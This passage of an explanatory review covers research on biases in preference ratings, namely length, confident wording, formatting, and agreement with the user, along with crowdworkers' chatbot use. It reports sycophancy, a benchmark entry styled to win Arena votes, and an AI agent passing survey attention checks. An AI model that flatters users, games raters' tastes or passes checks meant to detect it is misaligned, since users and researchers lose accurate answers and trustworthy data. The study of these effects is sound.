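| 800–1,000 | 913 words | 0.63 | 67.0% |

The win rate rises until answers reach about 700 words and then drops, even though information mass keeps growing. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to lower desirability, for instance because very long answers are less consistent. Zhao and colleagues found a similar curve in reward models, whose scores rose with length at first and then levelled off.

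The distinction explains why adding detail to an answer helps but repeating it doesn't. But the formula is only a sketch, because it adds a probability to an entropy, a different kind of quantity, without showing how to weight them. The researchers also did not measure desirability independently, so they can explain a longer answer's win by its information mass or its loss by its desirability, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

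Entropy does not measure usefulness either. In the Canberra example, the paragraphs about the city's design competition add information whether or not the user wants it. A judge who rewards every extra fact, but not padding, may therefore still have a length bias.

### Are LLM judges more biased than people?

In the human study by Hu and colleagues, people and GPT-4 judged the same answers, so their preferences can be compared directly. The table shows how often each preferred a model's detailed answers to the usual references, and then to references of similar length.

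| Model that wrote the detailed answers | People | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.6% → 56.0% | 65.8% → 55.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.1% → 42.0% | 50.8% → 43.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 45.5% → 40.0% | 42.7% → 38.9% |

Matching the lengths lowered the human figures by four to six points. GPT-4's figures fell by more than that for its own answers (10.5 points) and Llama's (7.8), but not for Qwen's (3.8).

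People penalized very short answers more than GPT-4 did. Matching the lengths raised people's preference for GPT-4's concise answers by 18.8 points, compared with 12.5 points when GPT-4 was the judge. Replacing these people with GPT-4 would have helped long answers in some cases and short answers in others.

The gap was larger in the speech experiment, where the models preferred richer wording but people showed no clear preference. *AudioJudge* (2025) also found that every speech model it tested favoured longer answers on pairs with tied ratings. A tied rating records no preference, so a human preference for length could not appear in those pairs, and the result doesn't show that the models are more biased than people.

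Hu and colleagues give one example in which the prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of well over 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one. But these people were specialists in language models, and a crowdworker paid per task might have chosen differently.

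## Do confident wording and polished formatting mislead raters?

Raters can notice headings at a glance and a confident tone within a sentence or two. Finding a wrong date takes longer, because the rater has to suspect it and then look it up. Suppose one answer states that Australia's parliament moved to Canberra in 1937, and the other reads "I think it was 1927, but please check". A rater who doesn't know the year and doesn't look it up can judge only by the wording, which favours the wrong answer.

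Trusting a confident tone is often sensible. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 25 people play a quiz about obscure capital cities with an AI helper whose confident answers were always right and whose hesitant ones were always wrong. Players decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up, then found out whether they had decided well. Over 50 rounds, they decided correctly 97% of the time.

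The shortcut fails when confident answers are often wrong. In a second group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and players relied on such answers 73% of the time. Real models can be much worse. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to state how certain they were, 47% of the confidently worded answers were wrong. Preference raters also rarely find out which answer was right, so they have little chance to learn when a confident tone is misleading.

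### An experiment with hidden instructions

The most direct test of this effect on raters comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Some answers came from the models' normal settings. For the others, the researchers added one of four instructions that the raters could not see:

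- respond in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way;
- respond authoritatively, assertively and persuasively;
- use short words and simple language, as if talking to a child;
- use complex language, long words and technical terms.

This produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers from Prolific marked whether each answer contained any of seven types of error, and a second group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. A third group rated how assertive and complex each answer was, which confirmed that the instructions had worked.

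An instruction to sound confident might also make a model get more facts wrong, so the researchers estimated the true error rates by carefully checking 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table shows how often the crowdworkers and the researchers found factual errors and answers that misrepresented information in the prompt. It leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents prompt: crowdworkers | Misrepresents prompt: researchers |
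|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers reported too few errors in every version, but tone made a large difference. They reported factual errors a little over half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. Assertive answers also seemed less repetitive to crowdworkers, who found repetition in 1.2% of them, while the researchers found it in 10.5%.

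Complex language did not hide errors, although Hosking and colleagues had expected that it would too, because it can make a writer seem knowledgeable. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers on factual errors was slightly smaller for complex answers than for simple ones.

### How far can we trust these error rates?

The researchers judged the true error rates themselves. They had designed the study around the idea that assertiveness hides errors, and a cautious answer is easy to recognise from its wording. Someone with no stake in the result would have been a better judge.

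Their estimates also come from few answers. The 300 examples were spread over five versions, and the percentages are consistent with 14 factual errors in 57 assertive answers and six in 48 cautious ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that assertive answers contained more errors.

But the case for bias doesn't depend on that. Crowdworkers reported factual errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, although the researchers' check found fewer errors in the cautious answers. Tone must therefore have affected the crowdworkers' judgements.

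It is less clear why crowdworkers missed so much. The instructions told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so the typical pair took less than two minutes and 50 seconds. In that time, a crowdworker had to read the prompt, which could be a news article, read both answers and check each for seven kinds of error. An assertive answer may have discouraged people from searching, or they may have had no time to search and guessed from the tone. The study can't separate these explanations. More time would help if people were too rushed to search, but it might do little if the assertive tone discouraged them.

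Pooling the labels may also have removed some correct ones. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers took the most common verdict among four raters, so an error that only one rater noticed usually went unrecorded.

### What an overall score leaves out

Preference raters don't usually report errors separately from their overall judgement of quality. In the first part of their study, Hosking and colleagues had some crowdworkers check 900 answers for ten types of error and others score the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. They then used a regression to estimate how many points each type of error took off the score.

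Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the prompt also lowered it, but much less. Refusals are easy to see, and raters agreed about them more than about factual errors (0.94 versus 0.64 on an agreement measure that corrects for chance).

Factual errors may have received a low weight because the people who scored quality didn't notice them, or because they noticed and didn't mind much. The estimated weight is also probably too low, because other crowdworkers marked the errors. If those workers missed most factual errors, as they did in the second experiment, many answers counted as correct were wrong, and the regression was partly comparing wrong answers with other wrong answers.

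Raters' general impressions of an answer also affected which errors they marked. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it lower than the other answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors and contradictions, even though being paired with the wrong prompt doesn't make an answer false or contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early opinion of an answer and then find faults that fit it.

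One apparent remedy is to have raters look for specific errors before giving an overall score, but its effect is hard to assess. Raters who had to do this gave scores that followed the errors they marked more closely. The checklist may have made them take errors more seriously. But the same person made both judgements, so someone who disliked an answer on first reading could have ticked more errors and then given it a low score.

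*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) also suggests that people overlook weak content. It tested smaller models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers often rated these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, yet training on more of ChatGPT's answers barely improved the models' benchmark results and made some worse. The models had learned to stay on task and sound like ChatGPT without closing the gap in ability. Staying on task is a real improvement, so tone probably doesn't fully explain the high ratings.

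Hosking and colleagues also cite work by Kabir and colleagues on programming questions, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. These figures don't measure how often people chose a wrong answer over a right one, because the ChatGPT answers they preferred could have been mainly the correct ones.

### Do confident answers get higher scores?

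In the experiment with hidden instructions, overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of causation is unclear. Raters may like confident answers, or they may find good answers more convincing.

The question's wording makes the second explanation more likely than it first appears. The form called the criterion "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, so raters were judging more than how certain it sounded. A correct, well-organised answer is persuasive for good reasons, so these ratings were almost bound to correlate somewhat with quality.

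The hidden instructions provide better evidence about cause, because the researchers chose the tone. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than normal ones, and cautious answers scored lowest. But the instruction to be cautious also changed the content of answers, which gave raters reasons other than tone to mark them down. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24% and made some other answers less useful. Asked how to make sloe gin, a model with this instruction replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin instead.

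An experiment to isolate the effect of tone on preference would have to keep every fact the same and change only phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I think". The evidence that confident wording makes raters miss errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that raters prefer it.

### Raters dislike doubt more than they like certainty

Zhou and colleagues looked for confident phrases in four preference datasets, including Anthropic's data and the labels from OpenAI's summarisation project. They expected to find these phrases more often in the answers that raters chose, but found them more often in the rejected answers.

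| Type of phrase | In chosen answers | In rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty, such as "I'm sure" | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Doubt, such as "I'm not sure" | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Both differences are small but statistically significant. In direct comparisons, raters chose answers that expressed doubt 9% less often than plain answers and 8% less often than answers that expressed certainty. Plain answers also did slightly better than answers that expressed certainty.

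Another of their experiments helps explain why certainty added nothing. They showed 25 people only the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's…", and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and on hesitant ones about 10% of the time. They also relied on plain openings such as "The answer is…" nearly 90% of the time, so a model can seem certain without saying that it is.

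One of the four datasets is synthetic, so some of the labels may not come from people. An answer that says "I'm not sure" may also contain less information, which is a good reason to reject it, and the researchers did not compare equally informative answers.

More recent results are less uniform. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find what distinguishes chosen from rejected answers without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's, and trained a small neural network to break the result into a few recurring differences. They then used a language model to describe each difference in words and a regression to estimate how much each one changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

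Across several sources of labels, attitudes to doubt varied:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 points |
| Reddit (upvotes) | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| Community Alignment | Says that the answer depends on the person's circumstances | +1 point |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
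| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |

PRISM's raters talked to chatbots about subjects such as abortion and religion, and they disliked both strong opinions and silence. On these subjects, raters did not always reward confidence.

These figures cover subjective conversations. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the figures don't show how raters react to hedging about a fact such as a date. The first feature in the table also combines admitting uncertainty about a detail, which may be honest, with avoiding the question, which is unhelpful. A regression on the combined feature can't show which of the two raters disliked.

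### Answers that agree with the user

Raters can also mistake agreement with their own beliefs for accuracy. A user who mistakenly believes that parliament moved to Canberra in 1937 will think an answer that repeats the date is more accurate than one that corrects it. The risk is greatest when the rater and the user are the same person, as in Chatbot Arena. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

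In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user, using 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and writing quality. The researchers then used these judgements to predict the human choice, with a regression much like the one LMSYS used for style. When all other features were equal, having more of any one feature raised an answer's chance of winning to at most about 56%.

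Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. A model using these features predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. But the result depends on how well GPT-4 recognised truthfulness. If it accepted some of the users' false claims, it may have labelled answers that agreed with them as truthful.

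The study also leaves open whether raters rewarded flattery or preferred answers that agreed with a user who was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate the two. They had a language model assess whether each user claim in three datasets was valid, then score the answers from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit agreement). The model matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test examples.

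| Dataset | Chosen answer agrees more | Equal | Chosen answer agrees less | More agreeable answer wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak and emphasise the gap between the first and third columns, which is 10.6 points for Anthropic's data and 1.5 for Community Alignment. It looks weak partly because of ties, since raters can't favour the more agreeable answer when both agree equally. When ties are left out, as in the last column, raters in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable answer about as often as raters in Anthropic's data chose the longer one. These figures aren't adjusted for other qualities of the agreeable answers, which may explain part of the preference.

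The researchers then compared different types of claim. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the chosen answer agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

| The user's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Factual and contested | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or personal, and contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
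| Moral or personal, and invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, raters preferred agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral or personal claim was invalid, which fits the researchers' conclusion that much of the preference is appropriate. The Chatbot Arena data don't fit it well, because their figure for invalid moral or personal claims is the largest in the table. That figure may be imprecise, since the paper includes any group with more than 100 comparisons. Still, it is a sign that people who vote on answers to their own prompts may reward an answer for taking their side.

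The preference for agreement rose with the stakes in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that differences in instructions matter. Anthropic's crowdworkers had to choose the more helpful answer, Arena voters pick whichever answer they prefer, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so this explanation remains untested.

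### Lists, bold type and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the formatting of chosen and rejected answers in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The chosen answers were more likely to use bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. Some differences were small, such as that for exclamation marks, which appeared in 18.5% of chosen answers and 15.8% of rejected ones. GPT-4's choices usually favoured the same features more strongly. They also favoured emojis and links, which the researchers did not find in people.

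The chosen answers were also longer, averaging 192 words compared with 160, and a longer answer has more room for lists and exclamation marks. If voters wanted more content, these raw differences exaggerate the effect of formatting.

To isolate the effect of each feature, the researchers took 200 answers that had it and removed only that feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time. All the judges in this test were models, so it doesn't measure how often people would make the same choices.

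In 2024, LMSYS found that length mattered far more than lists, headings or bold text. Later studies of human votes took length into account and found larger effects from formatting. According to Movva and colleagues, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate in Chatbot Arena by 19 points at equal length. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points.

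*RSI Arena* (2026) collected votes on answers from ten models and used a regression to control for style. Lists had a coefficient of 0.29, bold text 0.22 and length 0.17, while headings had no effect. This order is the reverse of what LMSYS found, but each model took part in only 213 to 276 comparisons, so the result could be specific to these models.

### The Llama 4 entry in Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, a dispute over Chatbot Arena showed what a developer can gain by adapting a model to voters' tastes. Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick, reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2025), advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

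Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for download, but not the version that had earned the score. Users soon noticed that the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one in the Arena. LMArena, which now runs the site, released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons.

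In a statement that Willison quoted, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its rules. Meta said it was testing different versions and had optimised this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry experimental. When LMArena tested the public version, it did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

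The episode is only suggestive because it was not an experiment. Meta may have changed the content of the answers as well as their style, and nobody has shown how much of the difference in ranking came from emojis or formatting. The comparisons do fit the study by Movva and colleagues, in which Arena voters favoured jokes, exclamations and emojis. The earlier *From Lists to Emojis* found no human preference for emojis in older Arena votes, but it counted emojis on their own, whereas Movva and colleagues measured an informal, expressive tone as a whole.

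### Isn't style part of what people want?

*From Lists to Emojis* uses a 50% win rate as the unbiased result when two answers differ only in format. That standard is too strict for people, because format can make one answer better than the other. Someone who asks how to change a tyre may reasonably prefer numbered steps to a dense paragraph with the same content, and if the steps are easier to follow, it is sound to choose them every time.

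Raters' preference for lists is also strong and widespread. Movva and colleagues found that structured formatting predicted preferences across the datasets they studied. If a large majority of raters still prefer lists when they know the content is the same, a developer has little reason to call their labels noise.

However, raters differ in the styles they prefer. In Community Alignment, an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs to lists, and individual tastes varied more on this feature than on any other. PRISM's raters disliked the informal tone that Arena's voters liked. Pooled labels hide these differences. Movva and colleagues showed that a system can instead learn a rater's taste in layout from a few conversations, although this improved their predictions only slightly.

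A preference for confident wording is much harder to defend as a matter of taste. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the first group of crowdworkers had to say whether an answer contained factual errors, and liking a confident style is no reason to mark a false statement as true. Hedges also tell the reader how far to trust an answer, so raters who penalise every hedge also penalise those that express real uncertainty.

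*From Lists to Emojis* describes cases in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content, but none of these studies tested whether human raters miss the same factual error more often in a well-formatted answer than in a plain one. Raters' preference for lists and bold text could therefore be a harmless taste, a distraction from mistakes, or both.

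## How many crowdworkers use chatbots for their tasks?

A rater who wants to save effort can guess from length or tone, or she can paste the two Canberra answers into a chatbot, ask which is better and submit its choice. The label then reflects the chatbot's judgement rather than the human judgement the company paid for.

Researchers have measured how often crowdworkers use chatbots, mostly in surveys and writing tasks, and their results range from 1% to 84%. The figures are hard to compare because researchers studied different tasks on different platforms, and some counted workers while others counted completed tasks.

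### Summarising medical abstracts in 2023

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 MTurk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words. They ran the task around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, and chose it partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. They also had summaries that people had written for an earlier version of the task in 2019, before such chatbots existed.

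The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, on 128 of the older summaries, the 16 original abstracts and 320 summaries by ChatGPT. It sorted 99% of unseen test texts correctly. They then used it to estimate the probability that ChatGPT had written each of 46 new summaries.

Counting every summary with a probability above 50% gives 21 of the 46, or 46%. Counting only those above 98% gives 15, or 33%. The published range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects the choice of cut-off. The real uncertainty is larger because the sample is small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

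The researchers also logged keystrokes to check the classifier. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, but many had only pasted parts of the abstract. Thirteen of the pasted summaries, however, had little text in common with the abstract. The classifier attributed ten of these to ChatGPT, which fits with workers having pasted in a chatbot's answer.

In a second, weaker check, the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. This suggests that it rarely mistakes human writing for synthetic text. But when a third of all summaries are classified as synthetic, five picked at random would all be classified as human about one time in eight.

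### The same task on Prolific

On 3 July 2023, a larger team repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific and gave them no instructions about chatbots. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) used the classifier's probabilities to estimate chatbot use in three ways:

- *Count* the summaries with a probability above 50%. This gave 33.3%.
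- *Average* the probabilities, after adjusting them so that, for example, about 70% of the summaries with a probability of 70% really are synthetic. A doubtful case then adds less to the total than a clear one. This gave 35.2%.
- *Correct* the count for the classifier's known error rates. If it flags a share s of all summaries, catches a share c of the synthetic ones and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, the true share is (s − f) / (c − f). This gave 35.4%.

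All three methods rely on the same classifier, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the classifier mistook Prolific workers' own writing style for a chatbot's, all three estimates would be too high.

Data on copying and pasting offer more independent evidence. The classifier didn't have these data, but it flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text and only 9% of the others. Even if every flag in the second group was a mistake, and the classifier wrongly flagged 9% of all human summaries, the formula would still put the share of synthetic summaries at 27% or more. The version published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025 lists 161 workers instead of 168, with the same percentages.

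Later that month, the team ran an experiment on deterring chatbot use. Workers who faced no deterrent did the same task as before, and estimates of their chatbot use varied by method. The classifier put it at 27.6%, while 15.8% of the workers admitted to using ChatGPT. Strict rules for detecting impossibly fast work or text from ChatGPT's web page gave 10.9%.

The strict rules miss anyone who works slowly and pastes cleanly, so a low figure is expected. Self-reports also miss many users. Across the whole experiment, only 11 of the 31 people identified by the strict rules admitted using a chatbot.

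### What survey participants reported in 2024

In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34.3% of a 2024 Prolific sample reported using AI to answer open-ended survey questions.

This nearly matches the classifier's estimate for summaries, but the match may be a coincidence. The classifier estimated the share of summaries that looked synthetic in a single task, while this figure is the share of people who reported using AI and doesn't show how many of their answers were affected.

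*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) had language models answer the same open-ended questions as survey participants and measured how closely each participant's answer resembled the models' answers. Four of its seven surveys dated from 2021, so participants presumably wrote those answers without a chatbot. According to Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, the study estimated that participants used chatbots for roughly 30% of open-ended answers in surveys after the release of ChatGPT.

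### One survey on two platforms

Xu and Malkin ran their own survey in July and August 2025 on how people felt about drones collecting data on them. It took about five minutes and paid $1.25. Fifty people took it on Prolific and 49 on MTurk. All of them lived in the United States and had an approval rating above 98%.

The web page recorded typing, copying and pasting. The researchers suspected chatbot use if a participant did any of the following:

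- copied a passage of at least ten words from the survey and pasted in a passage of at least ten words from elsewhere;
- pasted text at least once for every open-ended question, which would catch people who gave a chatbot screenshots instead of copied text;
- admitted to using AI.

These rules flagged four of the 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 on MTurk (83.7%). The groups were small, so the true rate on Prolific could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, but chance can't explain a gap this large between the platforms.

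Self-reports may be unreliable on MTurk, where a careless participant could tick "yes" without reading the question. But they make little difference to the result, because copying and pasting alone flagged 39 of the 49 people (80%).

It is less clear how many independent people the MTurk figure represents. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Xu and Malkin think this may indicate coordination. If a few groups ran many accounts, the 83.7% figure is weak evidence of how a typical MTurk worker behaves.

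In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell MTurk worker identities. He found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who spoke little or no English. These workers have an obvious reason to use a chatbot when a survey asks for a paragraph in English.

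Xu and Malkin also could not confirm that any particular answer came from a chatbot. A few people may prefer to write in another program and paste the result.

### Matching chat histories to completed tasks

For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked 767 people to share their Prolific records. These people had already donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study, so the researchers did not have to guess at chatbot use from the text of the answers. All 767 had used ChatGPT at least weekly when they joined the earlier study. Of the 425 who agreed to share their Prolific records, 408 had usable ones.

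These records cover 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, about 1,750 per person. The researchers analysed them in three steps:

1. They noted when each worker started and finished each task. They left out tasks that took more than two hours or fell outside the period covered by the worker's ChatGPT history.
2. They looked for messages that the worker had sent to ChatGPT during the task. They found at least one in 12,564 submissions, or 1.76%.
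3. They had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read those exchanges. It counted a submission as AI-assisted if ChatGPT had supplied or materially shaped at least one response that the study wanted from the participant. Unrelated chats and questions about payment did not count.

The result was 7,100 AI-assisted submissions, or 1.00% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72% to 1.32%. The researchers counted help from ChatGPT whether or not the study allowed it.

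Luna made some mistakes. The lead author classified 100 of the overlapping submissions himself and agreed with Luna on 88. But even if Luna had missed every case of assistance it could have found, the rate could not exceed the 1.76% from the second step. The researchers also couldn't see what workers finally submitted, so some workers may have asked ChatGPT and then ignored its answer.

Although assistance was rare, 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission. A single use is enough to count, even for a worker with 1,750 submissions. A single mistake by Luna can also add a worker who never used ChatGPT, so the 68.4% figure is more sensitive to errors than the 1.00% figure. Only 13.5% of workers had assistance on 2% or more of their submissions.

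The 21 workers with the most assisted submissions, 5% of the sample, made 64.1% of all assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate of assisted submissions would be 0.40%. Their own rate works out at about 5.5%, so even the heaviest users did most of their tasks without visible help from ChatGPT.

Workers also tended to use ChatGPT for only part of a task. In 40% of assisted submissions, they had just one exchange with it. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the task's duration.

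Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable increase in chatbot use over more than three years. People who used ChatGPT more in daily life were more likely to use it on a study, and chatbot use was more common in longer and better-paid tasks. People may seek help because a task is long, but asking a chatbot can also make a task take longer.

### Why do so few people admit it?

For the same paper, the researchers surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026, without selecting them for AI use. They asked 504 of the workers directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes.

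The others took part in a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing anything about themselves. Participants read a list of statements, which for some includes the sensitive one, and report only how many are true. If the average count is 1.50 without the sensitive statement and 1.64 with it, about 14% of people must have counted it as true. The actual experiment's estimate was 14.2%, not clearly different from 11.3%, so embarrassment doesn't seem to explain the low figure.

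These numbers seem inconsistent with the chat histories. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68.4% of those weekly users had used it on a study, the same share as among the donors, then at least 43% of all the surveyed workers had done so, almost four times the share who reported it.

Some people may have forgotten a single question they asked ChatGPT two years earlier, or not counted it as help. The donors may also have completed more studies and so had more opportunities to use a chatbot. Either way, self-reports of having "ever" used a chatbot are unreliable.

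### Can 1%, 35% and 84% all be right?

The table brings the main estimates together.

| Data from | Platform | Task | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | MTurk | Summarising an abstract | Classifier | 33–46% of summaries |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Summarising an abstract | Classifier | 33–35% of summaries |
| 2024 | Prolific | Open-ended survey questions | Self-report | 34% of people |
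| Summer 2025 | Prolific | Survey about drones | Copying, pasting and self-report | 8% of people |
| Summer 2025 | MTurk | Survey about drones | Copying, pasting and self-report | 84% of people |
| 2022–2026 | Prolific | Studies of all kinds | Chat histories | 1% of submissions, 68% of people at least once |
| July 2026 | Prolific | Any study so far | Self-report | 11% of people |

Even if most workers have used a chatbot, the share of submissions written with one can be small. Suppose 100 workers each complete 1,000 tasks, and 68 of them use a chatbot on 15 tasks each. Then 68% of the workers have used a chatbot, but only 1,020 of the 100,000 submissions, or about 1%, are chatbot-assisted.

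That does not explain the estimates for summaries, because almost every worker in those studies wrote just one, so the share of workers who used a chatbot was nearly the same as the share of submissions. The choice of task probably matters most for these estimates. If 1 in 50 Prolific submissions were a writing task like this, 35% of those involved a chatbot, and no other submissions did, the overall rate would be 0.7%. Sehgal and colleagues also consider the earlier results compatible with theirs, since chatbot use can be common in some tasks and rare overall.

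Xu and Malkin's survey shows that chatbot use also differs between platforms. This difference may have grown over time, because the two 2023 studies of summaries found fairly similar rates on MTurk and Prolific. But those studies used a different task and method from the survey, which could also explain why they found a smaller difference.

Detection errors could account for some of the remaining differences. Counting everyone who copies or pastes, for example, would produce figures that are much too high. In a pilot survey for *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, which the paper treats only as a sign of possible chatbot use. In Xu and Malkin's study, about 61 of 199 participants copied or pasted something, but the researchers suspected only 46 of using a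 chatbot.

Chat histories are more likely to miss cases, because they don't show what a worker asked another chatbot and may not include deleted conversations. But these gaps would have to be very large to explain the difference between 1% and 35%. If the workers had used other chatbots as often as ChatGPT, and never both on the same study, the rate would be 2%.

### Is AI an existential threat to online research?

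Before the chat histories became available, researchers had begun to debate how worried to be. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested an AI agent that completes whole surveys on its own. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Blakely (2025), in *AI bots ‘can pass as humans in online political surveys’*, quoted Westwood's conclusion that "we can no longer trust that survey responses are coming from real people".

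The test showed that an agent can pass as a person, but it did not measure how many agents take surveys. Westwood cited the 34.3% from the 2024 self-reports as a sign of the problem's scale but acknowledged that researchers had no precise measure.

Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, extended the warning to reaction-time experiments. Among 39 Prolific participants, they found several whose reaction times looked like computer-generated random numbers. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the researchers didn't know whether any of these participants was a bot, and the suspicious patterns did not all occur in the same people.

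Westwood and a colleague, Frederick, replied that contamination was "real and substantial" and presented an audit of one platform. In another reply, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that this debate mixed up three things:

- a person who uses a chatbot to help with some answers;
- an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link;
- an agent that keeps up its own account on a platform and takes surveys without human involvement.

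They argue that Westwood demonstrated the second, but that a threat to the whole field would require the third. The third is much harder because platforms such as Prolific check identities and devices and track each account's behaviour across many surveys. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code and that the audit's questionnaire and method of choosing participants were not disclosed.

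The critics are not neutral, because Gordon works for Prolific and Rothschild used to advise the company. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. But Gordon and Rothschild also helped write the 2023 study that estimated chatbot use in a Prolific task at about 35%, so they have also published results that don't suit the company.

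### How many survey takers are AI agents?

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a further study, led by Gordon. The study's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Gordon doubts that even the flagged responses came from chatbots, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the chatbots he tested did better than people on nearly every measure. He suspects they came from old-fashioned scripts that fill in forms automatically.

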